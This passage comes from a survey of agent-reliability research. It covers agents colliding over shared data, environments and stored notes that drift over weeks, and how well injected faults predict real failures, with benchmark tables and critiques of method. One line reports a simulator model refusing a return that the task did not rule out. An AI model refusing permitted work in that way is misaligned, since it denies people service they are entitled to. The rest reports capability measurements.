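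Existing benchmarks had no tasks in which agents compete for the same records, so the team created some to test this systematically. They chose ten tasks from two benchmarks, one with simulated office work and one with cluster repairs. For each task, they wrote a conflicting task for a second agent and the conditions for a correct result. They ran every pair ten times with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct, but the team designed these pairs to collide, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents collide by chance. Standard database remedies fixed most of the failures but gave up the benefit of working in parallel. With locking, in which an agent reserves the records it uses until it finishes, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they took turns. Restarting an agent whenever its data changed was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times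 as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides what to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, but correctness was about 5% lower. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

Khan studied conflicts over shared text in two papers. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same entry in a shared store, and in all 20 trials at least one agent's work disappeared without an error. In a separate experiment, agents planned data pipelines with and without a check that rejects work based on outdated information. Without the check, 590 of 639 saved changes came from an agent with an outdated view of the shared data, compared with none of 638 with the check.

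A stale read does not always spoil the result, though. When each agent wrote its own part and only read the shared material, a language model acting as judge rated the results coherent in every run, whether or not the agents had read outdated material. When all the agents wrote one shared text, the final text contradicted itself more often with the check (100% of runs) than without it (85.6%), because the check preserved every agent's contributions, including incompatible ones. A test that counts stale reads may therefore report many failures that no user would notice.

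The check also depends on knowing what agents read. Khan's server detects reads through agents' web requests, and within a single step it detected only 26.1% of the references that agents made to shared data. An agent can reuse text it already holds without requesting it again, so a tester who logs only requests will miss many stale reads.

In the other paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o on three kinds of work. Agents made writes based on data that had changed since they read it in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the kind of work. Khan designed two of the workloads to produce the lowest and highest figures, and warns that those figures don't estimate how common the problem is. He also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. This is good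 evidence that such errors reach released software, but it doesn't show how often they affect users.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, come closest to observing unplanned collisions. They gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each agent tried every task once alone and once with permission to create sub-agents that work at the same time. The team read all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents and recorded 804 instances of coordination problems.

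Problems with shared files and merging accounted for 267 instances, 213 of which involved agents writing at the same time. The most common form was overwriting the finished product, with 120 instances. Since one run can contain several instances, at most a fifth of the runs had a problem with simultaneous writing.

No one had to design a conflict or write a new answer key for this study, because each task came with tests that check the final program. But the runs cost more than $20,000 at standard prices, and two people had to read each parallel run independently. Parallel work used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as working alone, so it costs more to test on every task.

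### When a person changes the record

These experiments test agents that interfere with one another, and the remedies don't carry over easily to a single agent when a person changes its records. CoAgent works because every agent's tool calls pass through the same software, which can notify one agent of another's changes. A customer who changes a booking on the airline's website bypasses that software, which then can't notify the agent.

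The rule for a correct result also changes. Khan gives the example of a travel-booking agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent books the 14th. The user has a ticket for the wrong day, but Lyu and colleagues' rule counts the result as correct because it would be the same if the agent had finished booking before the user changed the date. The grading criteria for this case need to include that the user's latest decision takes priority, and whether the agent should check the date again, amend the booking or ask the user.

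Khan constructed this example and did not measure how agents handle it. He calls finding records of such failures in production systems an open research question. None of the experiments on colliding agents or the eight suites counted earlier includes a person who edits the records. The nearest test is one of Gupta's changes to the request, in which the user corrects an instruction. The agent is given that correction, so it doesn't have to discover that anything has changed.

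Testing one agent against one person would be simpler than racing two agents. In a simulated airline, a program between the agent and the database could wait until the agent looks up a reservation, then change the travel date before passing on the agent's next call. Because the lookup triggers the edit, the change would fall between the reading and the booking in every run where the agent reads the record, however long the model takes to think. The tester would still have to write an edit and an answer key for each task, and decide how the simulated customer should reply if the agent asks about the change.

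## What does it take to reproduce data and settings that change over weeks?

If a customer edits a travel date while an agent is booking the trip, the conflict lasts seconds. Other changes build up over weeks and across many tasks, as a company revises its policies, engineers reorganise a database and customers update their accounts. Even if each change is small, an agent that worked well in January can be making serious mistakes by March.

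### Four weeks at a refund desk

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent keeps notes between tasks so that it doesn't have to look everything up for each customer. In week 1 it writes down that customers have 30 days from purchase to return anything, that the date is in the field `purchase_date`, and that Ms Ortiz is a standard member. The table shows the next three weeks, assuming the agent rechecks its notes only when something fails.

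| Week | What changes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The company cuts the limit for electronics to 14 days | Refunds a laptop bought 20 days ago |
| 3 | Engineers split `purchase_date` into `order_date` and `delivery_date` | Asks for the old field, gets an error and finds the new one |
| 4 | Premium members get 60 days, and Ms Ortiz upgrades | Refuses to refund a coat she bought 45 days ago |

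Only the database change in week 3 produces an error message. It is also the easiest of the three to test, because it is little more than a renaming. In weeks 2 and 4 every call succeeds and every record looks normal, but the agent gives the wrong answer.

### Drift in the company and drift in the notes

Environment drift is a change in the rules, fields or records. Stale stored knowledge is information the agent wrote down earlier that is no longer true. An agent without notes reads the policy for every refund, so it would handle the laptop refund correctly in week 2 if it understood the new page. An agent with notes can get it wrong by relying on them, even though it could look up the current policy with one call.

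Testers can separate the two problems by running the same tasks and varying what carries over. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) has three conditions. "Reset" restores the workspace and the agent's stored state each time. "Frozen" preserves both but stops the agent from revising its memory and skills, while "evolving" preserves both and lets it revise them. Comparing frozen with evolving shows whether the revisions help.

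Another approach is to test the notes without a live environment. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information conflicts with an earlier memory, and 1,200 questions about them. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions. They also struggled to recognize that one change can invalidate related memories, as Ms Ortiz's upgrade changes her refund limit as well as her membership.

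### Why weeks are expensive

A tester can rename a field with one rule in a translating program, but the refund desk requires a small simulated company whose records carry over between tasks. If the agent refunds the laptop in week 2, the money should still be gone in week 3. If the tester lets such mistakes stand, two agents will soon be working with different records. Restoring the correct records each week keeps the runs comparable, but then an early mistake has no effect on later weeks.

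The tester also has to update everything that depends on each change. Splitting `purchase_date` affects the customer records, the tools that read them, the descriptions of those tools and the refund calculation. If the tester misses one, the agent may fail because of a bug in the test.

The answer key also grows. A hundred refund requests, each tried in all four weeks, need up to 400 answers, and the tester has to confirm that each request is still solvable. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan et al., 2026) avoids most of this work. It runs 1,588 tasks through six successive versions of a large collection of tools, which gives 9,528 combinations. Tools split, merge or disappear between versions, but the user's goal and the required changes to the database stay the same. Only the most efficient sequence of calls has to be worked out again, and a program does that and replays the result. Like renaming, this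 method saves work by leaving out changes that alter the correct outcome, such as a new refund limit, which changes who should get their money back.

Finally, waiting four weeks for each run is impractical. A simulated clock can skip ahead, but the database, the tools' replies, the emails and anything else that shows a date must match it. Recent benchmarks usually specify an order of events instead of dates, so that one version follows another or a change arrives just before a particular task.

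### ProEvolve: deriving each version from the last

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) addresses the consistency problem with a method called ProEvolve, which represents an environment as a graph. The nodes are fields, such as a customer's ID or an order number. Each arrow is either a relation between fields or a tool that leads from one piece of information to another. In the refund example, arrows would connect the purchase date to the tools that use it, so a tester could see what else has to change when the date does.

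A language model produces each new version in four steps:

1. It proposes a change and expresses it as an edit to the graph.
2. It updates the data structures, tools and tests to match.
3. The pipeline checks that the graph is consistent, the code runs and the change does what the proposal intended.
4. If no tool is broken, the result becomes the starting point for the next version.

In every sequence, the model makes three changes in the same order. It adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, then adds a shortcut, such as one tool that returns a customer's whole purchase history, and then removes something.

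Li and colleagues started from an online shop environment with 51 tools and a smaller airline environment. They report 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of the airline with 300 tasks. These totals count the starting version once per sequence, so 150 of the shop versions and 15 of the airline versions are new. Of the 150 new shop versions, 144 had no broken tools. In one faulty version, a single missing import statement made 36 tests fail.

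The table gives the share of task stages that five models completed in the shop. In the last column, the agents also had the raw record of their earlier interactions.

| Model | Starting version | Capability added | Shortcut added | Something removed | Removed, with earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% | 36% |
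| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% | 33% |

After the removals, four of the five models did worse than in the starting version. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, which the team attributes to retrying tools that no longer worked. But each version has its own newly generated tasks. Although the team balanced their difficulty, differences between versions still reflect both the change and the new tasks, which may be why GPT-5 did so much better after two changes than before any.

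The last column is weak evidence that old experience misleads models. Four models did worse with it, but in the starting version, before anything had changed, the same history raised DeepSeek's score by 15 points and lowered Qwen's by eight. Variation unrelated to outdated knowledge could explain much of the pattern.

### EvoArena: turning fixed benchmarks into chains

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on existing material instead of generating new companies. It has three sets of tasks, each made up of chains of related versions. Its success rates are averages over eight models.

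| Part | What changes | Source of the changes | Size | Success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Evo | file paths, commands, software versions, checks | scripted | 441 tasks in 89 chains | 43.6% |
| SWE-Chain-Evo | the code of a software project | recorded commits (saved code changes) | 493 steps in 50 chains | 27.9% |
| PersonaMem-Evo | a simulated user's preferences | scripted | 505 questions in 313 chains | 47.3% |

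(The paper's text gives slightly different averages for two of the three, 29.2% and 46.5%.)

In one Terminal-Bench-Evo chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on the same port, while successive versions change the deployment method, the folder, the permissions and the rules for code branches. The team builds each version from the previous version's environment, editing the instructions, files, reference solution and tests together. The reference solution then has to pass the new tests. The team built 356 new versions and dropped four.

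SWE-Chain-Evo follows the real order of changes in 12 software projects. After each step, it replaces the agent's code with the project's own solution, so a failed attempt can't affect the next step.

Xu and colleagues also measure how often an agent completes a whole chain. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual Terminal-Bench-Evo tasks but completed only 31.8% of the chains. They interpret such gaps as evidence that agents are unreliable when environments change. However, an agent that solved each of a chain's five versions independently 62.8% of the time would complete only about 10% of chains (0.628⁵). The actual figure is higher, probably because some tasks are easy in every version. A drop in success from the first version of a task to later ones would be better evidence that agents struggle with change.

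The scores also can't measure stale knowledge in the terminal tasks. Each task has up to five variants, and each variant comes with its own instructions. The team's agent for these tasks, Terminus 2, has no lasting memory of its own, so it has nothing to unlearn when the task changes.

The team then added a memory that logs each revision, with the old content, the new content and the reason for the change. The log would matter at the refund desk if customers who bought electronics before week 2 kept the 30-day limit, because the agent would need the old rule for some customers and the new one for others. With the log, GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of the terminal chains. The average gains per step were much smaller, between 0.4 and 2.4 points across the three parts.

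### ReScopeBench: silent changes in a stream of tasks

ReScopeBench most closely resembles the refund desk. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote its 18 simulated applications, including cinema booking, medical appointments and supplier payments, for *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*. Each application has a stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks, 352 in total. Each stream includes one to three unannounced changes, 26 in all. In the appointments system, for example, the rules for which patients need an in-person follow-up change just before the 11th task.

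The team first chose facts and rules that an agent could discover and reuse. They then wrote tasks that depend on this information, and changes that make some of it invalid. Each change has an updated answer key for the tasks and for the agent's notes. The environments also limit how much an agent can look up, since otherwise it could rediscover everything each time and not need notes.

Twenty models went through every stream twice, once keeping their notes and searchable history and once losing both after each task. In both runs, the application kept the agent's changes. The table shows five of the models, with scores out of 100.

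| Model | Notes cleared | Notes kept | Notes kept, first task after a change | Required updates in the notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

Keeping notes helped a lot, partly because the lookup limits make it hard to manage without them. Much of that advantage disappeared for a while after a change. After changes to where things are stored, the gap between keeping and clearing notes shrank by 36 points, then recovered almost completely by the fourth affected task. After changes to which tools do a job, the gap was still nearly nine points below its earlier level by the fourth affected task.

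Huang and colleagues also looked at 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before the change. The agents were slow to correct outdated information. Their notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept 88% to 91% of the information that was still valid.

In the file-storage application, the delay occurred mostly because agents had not yet looked at the directory listings. Of the 118 changed facts that agents eventually saw in a listing, they recorded 104 correctly by the end of the task in which they first saw them. They were less reliable at maintaining their records afterward. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new directory identifiers in one file but left the old ones in another, while Qwen3.8-Max recorded the new identifiers correctly but lost them two tasks later.

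A change can be hard to diagnose. In one case, GPT-5.5 had noted which directory to use for a document called Riverlight Ledger, and the directory changed before the seventh task. The delivery failed with an error about the delivery policy, although the policy had not changed. GPT-5.5 wrote a warning that its note was out of date, then looked up the directory two tasks later and corrected the note. The corrected note worked for five more deliveries.

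Too much checking also hurts performance. In a clinical-records task, the agent had a budget of 17 units, and each lookup used five and each correction two. All four models in the team's example had the necessary facts in their notes. GPT-5.4 used 15 units on rechecking and made one of the four corrections, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four.

Rewriting the notes from scratch after every change doesn't solve the problem either. Qiao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a library of written procedures for the first version of their tools. When they left the library unchanged, the model succeeded on 33.9% of tasks in later versions. Rebuilding it for each version gave 34.6%. Revising only the affected parts gave 36.8% and used about 40% fewer tokens than rebuilding.

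### What a compressed calendar leaves out

Jumping between versions doesn't reproduce gradual change. ProEvolve's first change adds about 11 tools on average to a shop that had 51, while a real shop might add them one at a time over a year. Old and new rules can also overlap, as when a company introduces a refund limit in one country first or leaves the old policy page online for a week. Δτ-Bench includes some of this overlap, since old and new tools can coexist and some descriptions are out of date. But its tools stay fixed during each task, as do the environments in Terminal-Bench-Evo, and ReScopeBench makes its changes between tasks. None of the three covers a refund rule that changes while the agent is halfway through a refund.

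Compression also makes changes more frequent, which affects how often an agent should check its notes. Suppose an agent rereads the policy before every $n$-th request, and the policy changes at a random point between two readings. If there are $m$ requests between changes, with $m$ at least as large as $n$, the share that the agent handles with an outdated policy is on average

$$\frac{n-1}{2m}$$

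ReScopeBench has one change per 13.5 tasks, so an agent that rereads the policy before every tenth task would be out of date a third of the time. In a shop with 1,000 refunds between changes, the same agent would be out of date for about 0.5% of requests. A developer who tunes an agent on frequent changes may end up with one that rereads the policy far too often for a company whose policy rarely changes.

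### Scripted change and recorded change

Which changes get tested also depends on what designers can script. In Terminal-Bench-Evo, 49.1% of the new versions change inputs, outputs or protocols, and only 4.6% change the meaning of the task, a policy or the evaluation rules. ProEvolve doesn't cover policy changes, permissions or tools whose behavior changes gradually, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. A language model rated ProEvolve's changes 4.76 out of 5 for realism, but it judged whether each change was plausible, not how often such changes happen.

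This pattern fits convenience bias, though it isn't inevitable. In Huang and colleagues' catalogue, 11 of the 26 changes in ReScopeBench are changes of rules. But the designers included even these only if an agent could detect the change with its tools and correct its notes within the lookup limits, which excludes changes that nobody could have noticed in time.

Using recorded history would avoid the designer's choices, and some systems have such records. Software projects keep every commit, which let Xu and colleagues build SWE-Chain-Evo. The Internet Archive keeps old web pages, which Ishmam and Marino (2026) used in *TimeWarp* to recreate the look of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions from different eras of web design. They found that agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and that text-based agents became brittle after fine-tuning on one version.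 However, the versions are reconstructions in the style of each era, often years apart, and the content and tasks stay the same. Companies seldom have public archives of their refund rules and customer records, and publishing the records would raise privacy problems. Another drawback of recorded history is that a model may have seen it in training.

None of these studies compares scripted evolution with the recorded history of the same system. EvoArena contains both kinds of change, but in different domains and with different agents, so its success rates of 43.6% and 27.9% don't show which kind is harder. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) combines real market data with generated data that has similar properties in a test of trading agents, but it uses the mixture to control the tasks. Li and colleagues compared ProEvolve with a simpler automatic method and found that ProEvolve's versions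 were more varied, but that doesn't show that they resemble the changes a real shop goes through.

A software project would be a practical place to compare scripted changes with real ones. Testers could take an old version of the code, have designers script a series of changes to it, and run the same agents on that series and on the changes the project actually went through. If the agents ranked the same way and failed for the same reasons on both, scripted changes would be a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least for software.

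## Do easy perturbations predict how agents fail in harder conditions?

The third claim is that favouring easy perturbations gives a wrong picture of reliability. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, because very few studies have tested the same agents on both artificial and natural perturbations.

An easy test is good enough for choosing between two agents if it correctly ranks how well they will do in real use. But a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how often the agent will fail, which can't be determined from the ranking alone.

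### High scores on a mild test

Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored close to 1 with injected faults or reformatted records, but the models' scores differed more when requests were reworded. The team calls it counterintuitive that the models coped with technical failures but had trouble with typos and casual phrasing.

The size of the disturbance may explain much of it. In the published pseudocode, the program around the tool retries failed calls, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. If the agent has to retry them itself, as the text describes, the test is much harsher.

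The table compares the two for a run of ten calls. The last row is the score of an agent that fails the task whenever it sees an error, which is the least robust an agent can be.

| | The program retries (pseudocode) | The agent retries (prose) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return an error to the agent | 2.1% | 20% |
| Ten-call runs with at least one error | 19% | 89% |
| Score of an agent that never recovers | 0.81 | 0.11 |

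Under the pseudocode, an agent that recovered from half of the errors would score about 0.90. In one pass over the 26 airline tasks, it would encounter errors in about five and fail two or three of those, too few to distinguish easily from ordinary variation. Under the prose version, a score near 1 would be impressive. The prose also specifies pauses of a few tenths of a second between attempts, which suit a program better than an agent, so the pseudocode is probably closer to what ran. The released code is worth checking before relying on the fault scores.

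Rewording affected every run. The simulated customer in τ-bench also had instructions to keep the new style in later messages, so the agent encountered it throughout the conversation. Some rewordings may also have lost information. The published procedure removes formatting debris and discards rewordings shorter than ten characters, but it describes no check that the meaning survived. The results therefore show that models were more sensitive to this amount of rewording than to this amount of failure, but not that phrasing is the greater danger in real use.

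A test on which nearly every agent scores 1 can't rank the agents, so it can't predict how they would rank in harder conditions. The team's overall robustness score is the mean of the fault, environment and rewording scores, which shrinks any difference that appears on only one of them. An agent that scores 1, 1 and 0.7 gets 0.9. Scores that barely vary also can't show whether robustness depends on task difficulty. The team found no systematic relationship between the two on GAIA and suggests that robustness is largely separate from complexity, but the finding is little evidence for that.

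### Failures with and without an error message

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with more faults and separates failures that come with an error message from failures that don't. Its 382 tasks cover 100 jobs, such as triaging patients in an emergency department or processing customs declarations. No public software exists for most of these jobs, so a language model simulates the environment. The model reads a description of the tools and the starting state, then generates a reply to each of the agent's calls.

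The team injects faults by adding rules to that model's instructions. In the explicit condition, some calls return a timeout or a server error. In the silent condition, the reply looks normal but has missing fields, a shortened list or an old value. A third condition mixes the two. Each run has two faults, and each fault affects two calls in a row. Tasks average 16 calls, so the faults affect roughly a quarter of them. Repeating the call after the fault has passed gives the correct reply, so every task stays solvable.

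| Model | No faults | Explicit errors | Silent data loss | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 62.8% | 45.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Average of nine models | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% | 54.4% |

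Explicit errors cost five points on average, even at this dose. Some of the high fault scores that Rabanser and colleagues report are therefore probably genuine, since models often do retry when a message reports a failure. Silent faults cost 14 points, and all nine models did worse with them than with explicit errors. (Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent faults are harder than the mixture, but five of the nine models did worse with the mixture.)

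Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 98% of its clean success rate under explicit errors and 70% under silent ones, so a good score on one condition may do little to predict the score on a closely related one. Both kinds of fault took the same effort to add, one more rule in a prompt, so this result doesn't compare tests that are easy to build with tests that are hard to build. Seven of the eight suites counted earlier inject errors, and a developer who tested Sonnet only with error messages would have called it almost perfectly robust.

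Explicit errors were somewhat more useful for ranking the agents. Across the nine models, success under explicit errors and success under silent ones have a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But success without any faults predicts the silent order just as well, at 0.75, so the explicit-error test adds information only about which agents lose the most. The share of fault-free success that a model kept under explicit errors has a correlation of 0.57 with the share it kept under silent ones, and Kimi K2.5 came last on both. With only nine models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine.

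The failure rate also depends on how many faults the testers choose to inject. In another experiment with mixed faults, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks with one fault per run, the same as with none, and 60.2% with four. Testers would need an operational profile to know which of these figures to publish.

Simulating an environment with a language model adds uncertainty. When Hu and colleagues replaced their usual simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2, the average success rate of eight agents fell from 67.9% to 29.3% on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 invented empty rooms in a hospital, left the right specialist out of a staff list, and refused a return that the task description didn't rule out. Even so, 21 of the 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order under both simulators. Rankings are easier to preserve when agents differ a lot in general ability.

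### The same models on two benchmarks

If robustness to perturbations were a stable property of an agent, its losses on one benchmark would predict its losses on another. The AgentPerturb experiments by Xu and colleagues can test this because they used the same ten models and the same 12 families of perturbation on two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across everyday software. The loss is the share of the clean score that the perturbations removed, and rank 1 is the smallest loss.

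| Model | Loss on APEX-Agents | Rank | Loss on Toolathlon | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 1 | 28.1% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 3 | 12.6% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 6 | 11.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% | 8 | 22.1% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 10 | 23.6% | 4 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two losses is about 0.05, which is practically zero. Success rates under perturbation agree better, with a correlation of about 0.6, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the other. Results from one benchmark could therefore help a buyer choose the agent that would complete the most work on the other, but not the agent that would lose the least.

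Noise accounts for some of this. Each benchmark contributed 25 tasks, and each model attempted each version of a task once. GLM-5.2 has the largest loss on Toolathlon, 55.6%, but it completed only four of the 25 clean tasks. If it had completed three, the loss would be 41%. The graders also differ, since APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the most harmful perturbations also differed between the two benchmarks. Across the five models with complete results, changing the procedures the agent should follow did the most damage of the 12 perturbation families on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon. A tester who used only one benchmark would have chosen the wrong weakness to fix for the other.

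The team also compared each model's loss with its score on a published index of general capability. Higher-scoring models showed a weak tendency to lose less on both benchmarks, but neither result was statistically significant. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash differ by one point on the index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its clean score and the other lost 46.6%.

AgentPerturb also contains good evidence that a small edit can do a lot of harm. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, removing one of the agent's tools lowered success by 5.3 points and adding a tool that doesn't exist lowered it by 4.3 points, but giving an existing tool a false description lowered it by 21.1 points. The sample is small (the last figure is a net loss of four tasks out of 19), but the pattern resembles the one in OccuBench. A call to a missing tool produces an error, whereas a tool with a false description still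 runs.

The team read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task but had completed the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 of the 30, its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the rest of the work. Because all 30 runs were failures, they can't show how often agents notice such problems in general.

These findings are evidence against a simple version of the third claim. A tester can produce a false tool description or a missing field in seconds, and both expose a serious weakness. Any misleading results here would come from testing only the easy faults that produce an error message.

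### Injected faults and real ones

The most direct comparison is in *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), which tested agents on finding the cause of a fault in a data pipeline, a chain of tables and queries in which each feeds the next. In one task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and the agent has to trace the error to an exchange-rate table that is a day out of date. The agent's answer is correct if it names the right table or query.

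The team created most of the faults with a program that breaks a working pipeline in one of 21 ways, such as deleting values, duplicating records or renaming a column. For comparison, they collected real mistakes from an existing benchmark of database users' problems. They put each user's faulty query in an otherwise working pipeline, along with the user's account of what the query should do.

They ran the comparison twice, with three models each time. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent found the cause, with the number of runs in brackets.

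| Model | Injected faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% (86) | 70% (20) |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% (86) | 45% (20) |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% (86) | 10% (20) |
| *Second comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% (128) | 97% (39) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% (128) | 5% (40) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% (128) | 0% (40) |

The two sets of faults had nothing in common in the first comparison. Kwok and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance,

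$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of fault type $k$ among the injected and the real faults. It is 0 when the two mixtures are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and here it was 1. The injected faults damaged data, structure or code, sometimes with an error message. Nearly all the real ones were queries that ran perfectly well and answered the wrong question.

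Even so, the models ranked in the same order both times, though the testers had not tried to match the mix of real faults. This is the best available evidence that testing agents with easy-to-create, artificial faults can correctly rank how well they handle real ones.

This evidence is still weak. Three models would keep their order by luck one time in six. Each trio also includes one model that is clearly stronger than another, and almost any task would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4o mini. In the second comparison, the order of the bottom two depends on two successful runs out of 40 versus none. If those two models were equally good, a gap of that size in the expected direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The task also has no version without injected faults, so nobody can separate the effect of the faults from the models' general ability.

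The order changed on a further set of 43 cases, most of them built on large pipelines from real business software. GPT-5 mini found four causes, GPT-5 found three and GPT-4o mini found two. Each model differed from the next by only one case, so this neither supports nor refutes the earlier result. Tasks that nearly every agent fails hide differences between agents just as well as tasks that nearly every agent passes.

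Failure rates on injected faults didn't predict failure rates on real ones. In the second comparison, moving from injected to real faults raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 29 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 36, so no single conversion factor would work for both models. The injected faults also came from a wider range of databases than the real ones, so the two sets differed in more than the kind of fault.

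The agents also failed differently on injected and real faults. On the injected faults, their wrong answers were usually too close to the symptom because they stopped tracing backwards too early. On the real faults in the first comparison, none of the 15 wrong answers that the team classified was too close to the symptom. Six were further back than the true cause, and nine were off the path altogether. Agents missed the faulty query and blamed the data that fed it. A developer who studied only the injected failures might train the agent to trace further back, which would make these mistakes more common.

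Part of the reason is that the two tasks use the user's report differently. With injected faults, the report was an optional clue. GPT-5 opened it in 3.5% of runs, and the two weaker models never did. With real faults, the report was the only statement of what the query should do, and every model read it every time.

Error messages can also reveal the cause of an injected fault. Renaming a column upstream often produces an error that names the column, so the agent can copy the answer from the message. In a test of this, GPT-5 mini received only a vague description of the problem and no detailed logs. Its success rate fell from 35% to 10% over 20 runs, and from 50% to zero on renamed columns. Real faults may be harder or easier than injected ones overall, but when a mistake produces no error, the agent has no message to copy from.

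Kwok and colleagues conclude only that injected faults broaden what a test covers without matching what happens in practice. The task is also narrow, because the agent investigates a fault that somebody has already noticed, whereas an agent that books flights has to notice the problem, deal with it and finish the booking.

### Scores that can't be compared

The robustness scores from these four studies are not directly comparable, because the studies disturb different amounts of a run and compute the score differently.

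| Study | What the testers changed | How much of a run it affects | How they computed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues (faults only) | Tool calls that fail | About 2% of calls, by the pseudocode | Success with faults divided by clean success, capped at 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Tool replies that fail or lose data | About a quarter of calls | The worst of three success rates divided by clean success |
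| Xu and colleagues | One of the four things the agent reads | One edit, in place from the start | Average loss over 12 families, as a share of the clean score |
| Kwok and colleagues | The pipeline the agent has to diagnose | The fault is the task | Share of causes found, with no clean run |

The choice of scoring formula can reverse the ranking of two agents. Hu and colleagues' worst-case score is 0.74 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so DeepSeek looks more robust. Averaging the three conditions gives 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.83 for Sonnet. The worst-case score suits a company that can't control which faults occur, while the average suits one that expects all three conditions about equally often.

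The same care applies within a study when clean rates differ. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss, 2.5%, but also the lowest clean score of the ten models, 40.0. After perturbation it scored 39.0, while Claude Opus 5 scored 68.2 despite losing 15.8%.

### What happened with images and software bugs

Researchers in two older fields have asked the same question with far more data. They reached different answers.

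In image recognition, testers had long measured robustness by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to photographs, which takes a few lines of code. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether classifiers that withstand these changes also withstand natural ones. They evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. The natural conditions included new photographs that other researchers had collected using the original test set's procedure, objects in unusual positions and settings, and neighbouring video frames.

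Models that are better on ordinary photographs also tend to be better on unusual ones, so the team had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the original ones. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

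Suppose standard models that score 75% on the original images typically score 63% on the new ones. A model that scores 75% on the original images and 64% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of one percentage point, regardless of how well it does on blurred images.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" found little or no transfer from artificial changes to natural ones. Training a model on noisy pictures made it better with noisy pictures, but when photographs changed naturally, it usually did no better than its accuracy on the standard test would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which helped in several cases but still left a large gap between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on the naturally changed photographs.

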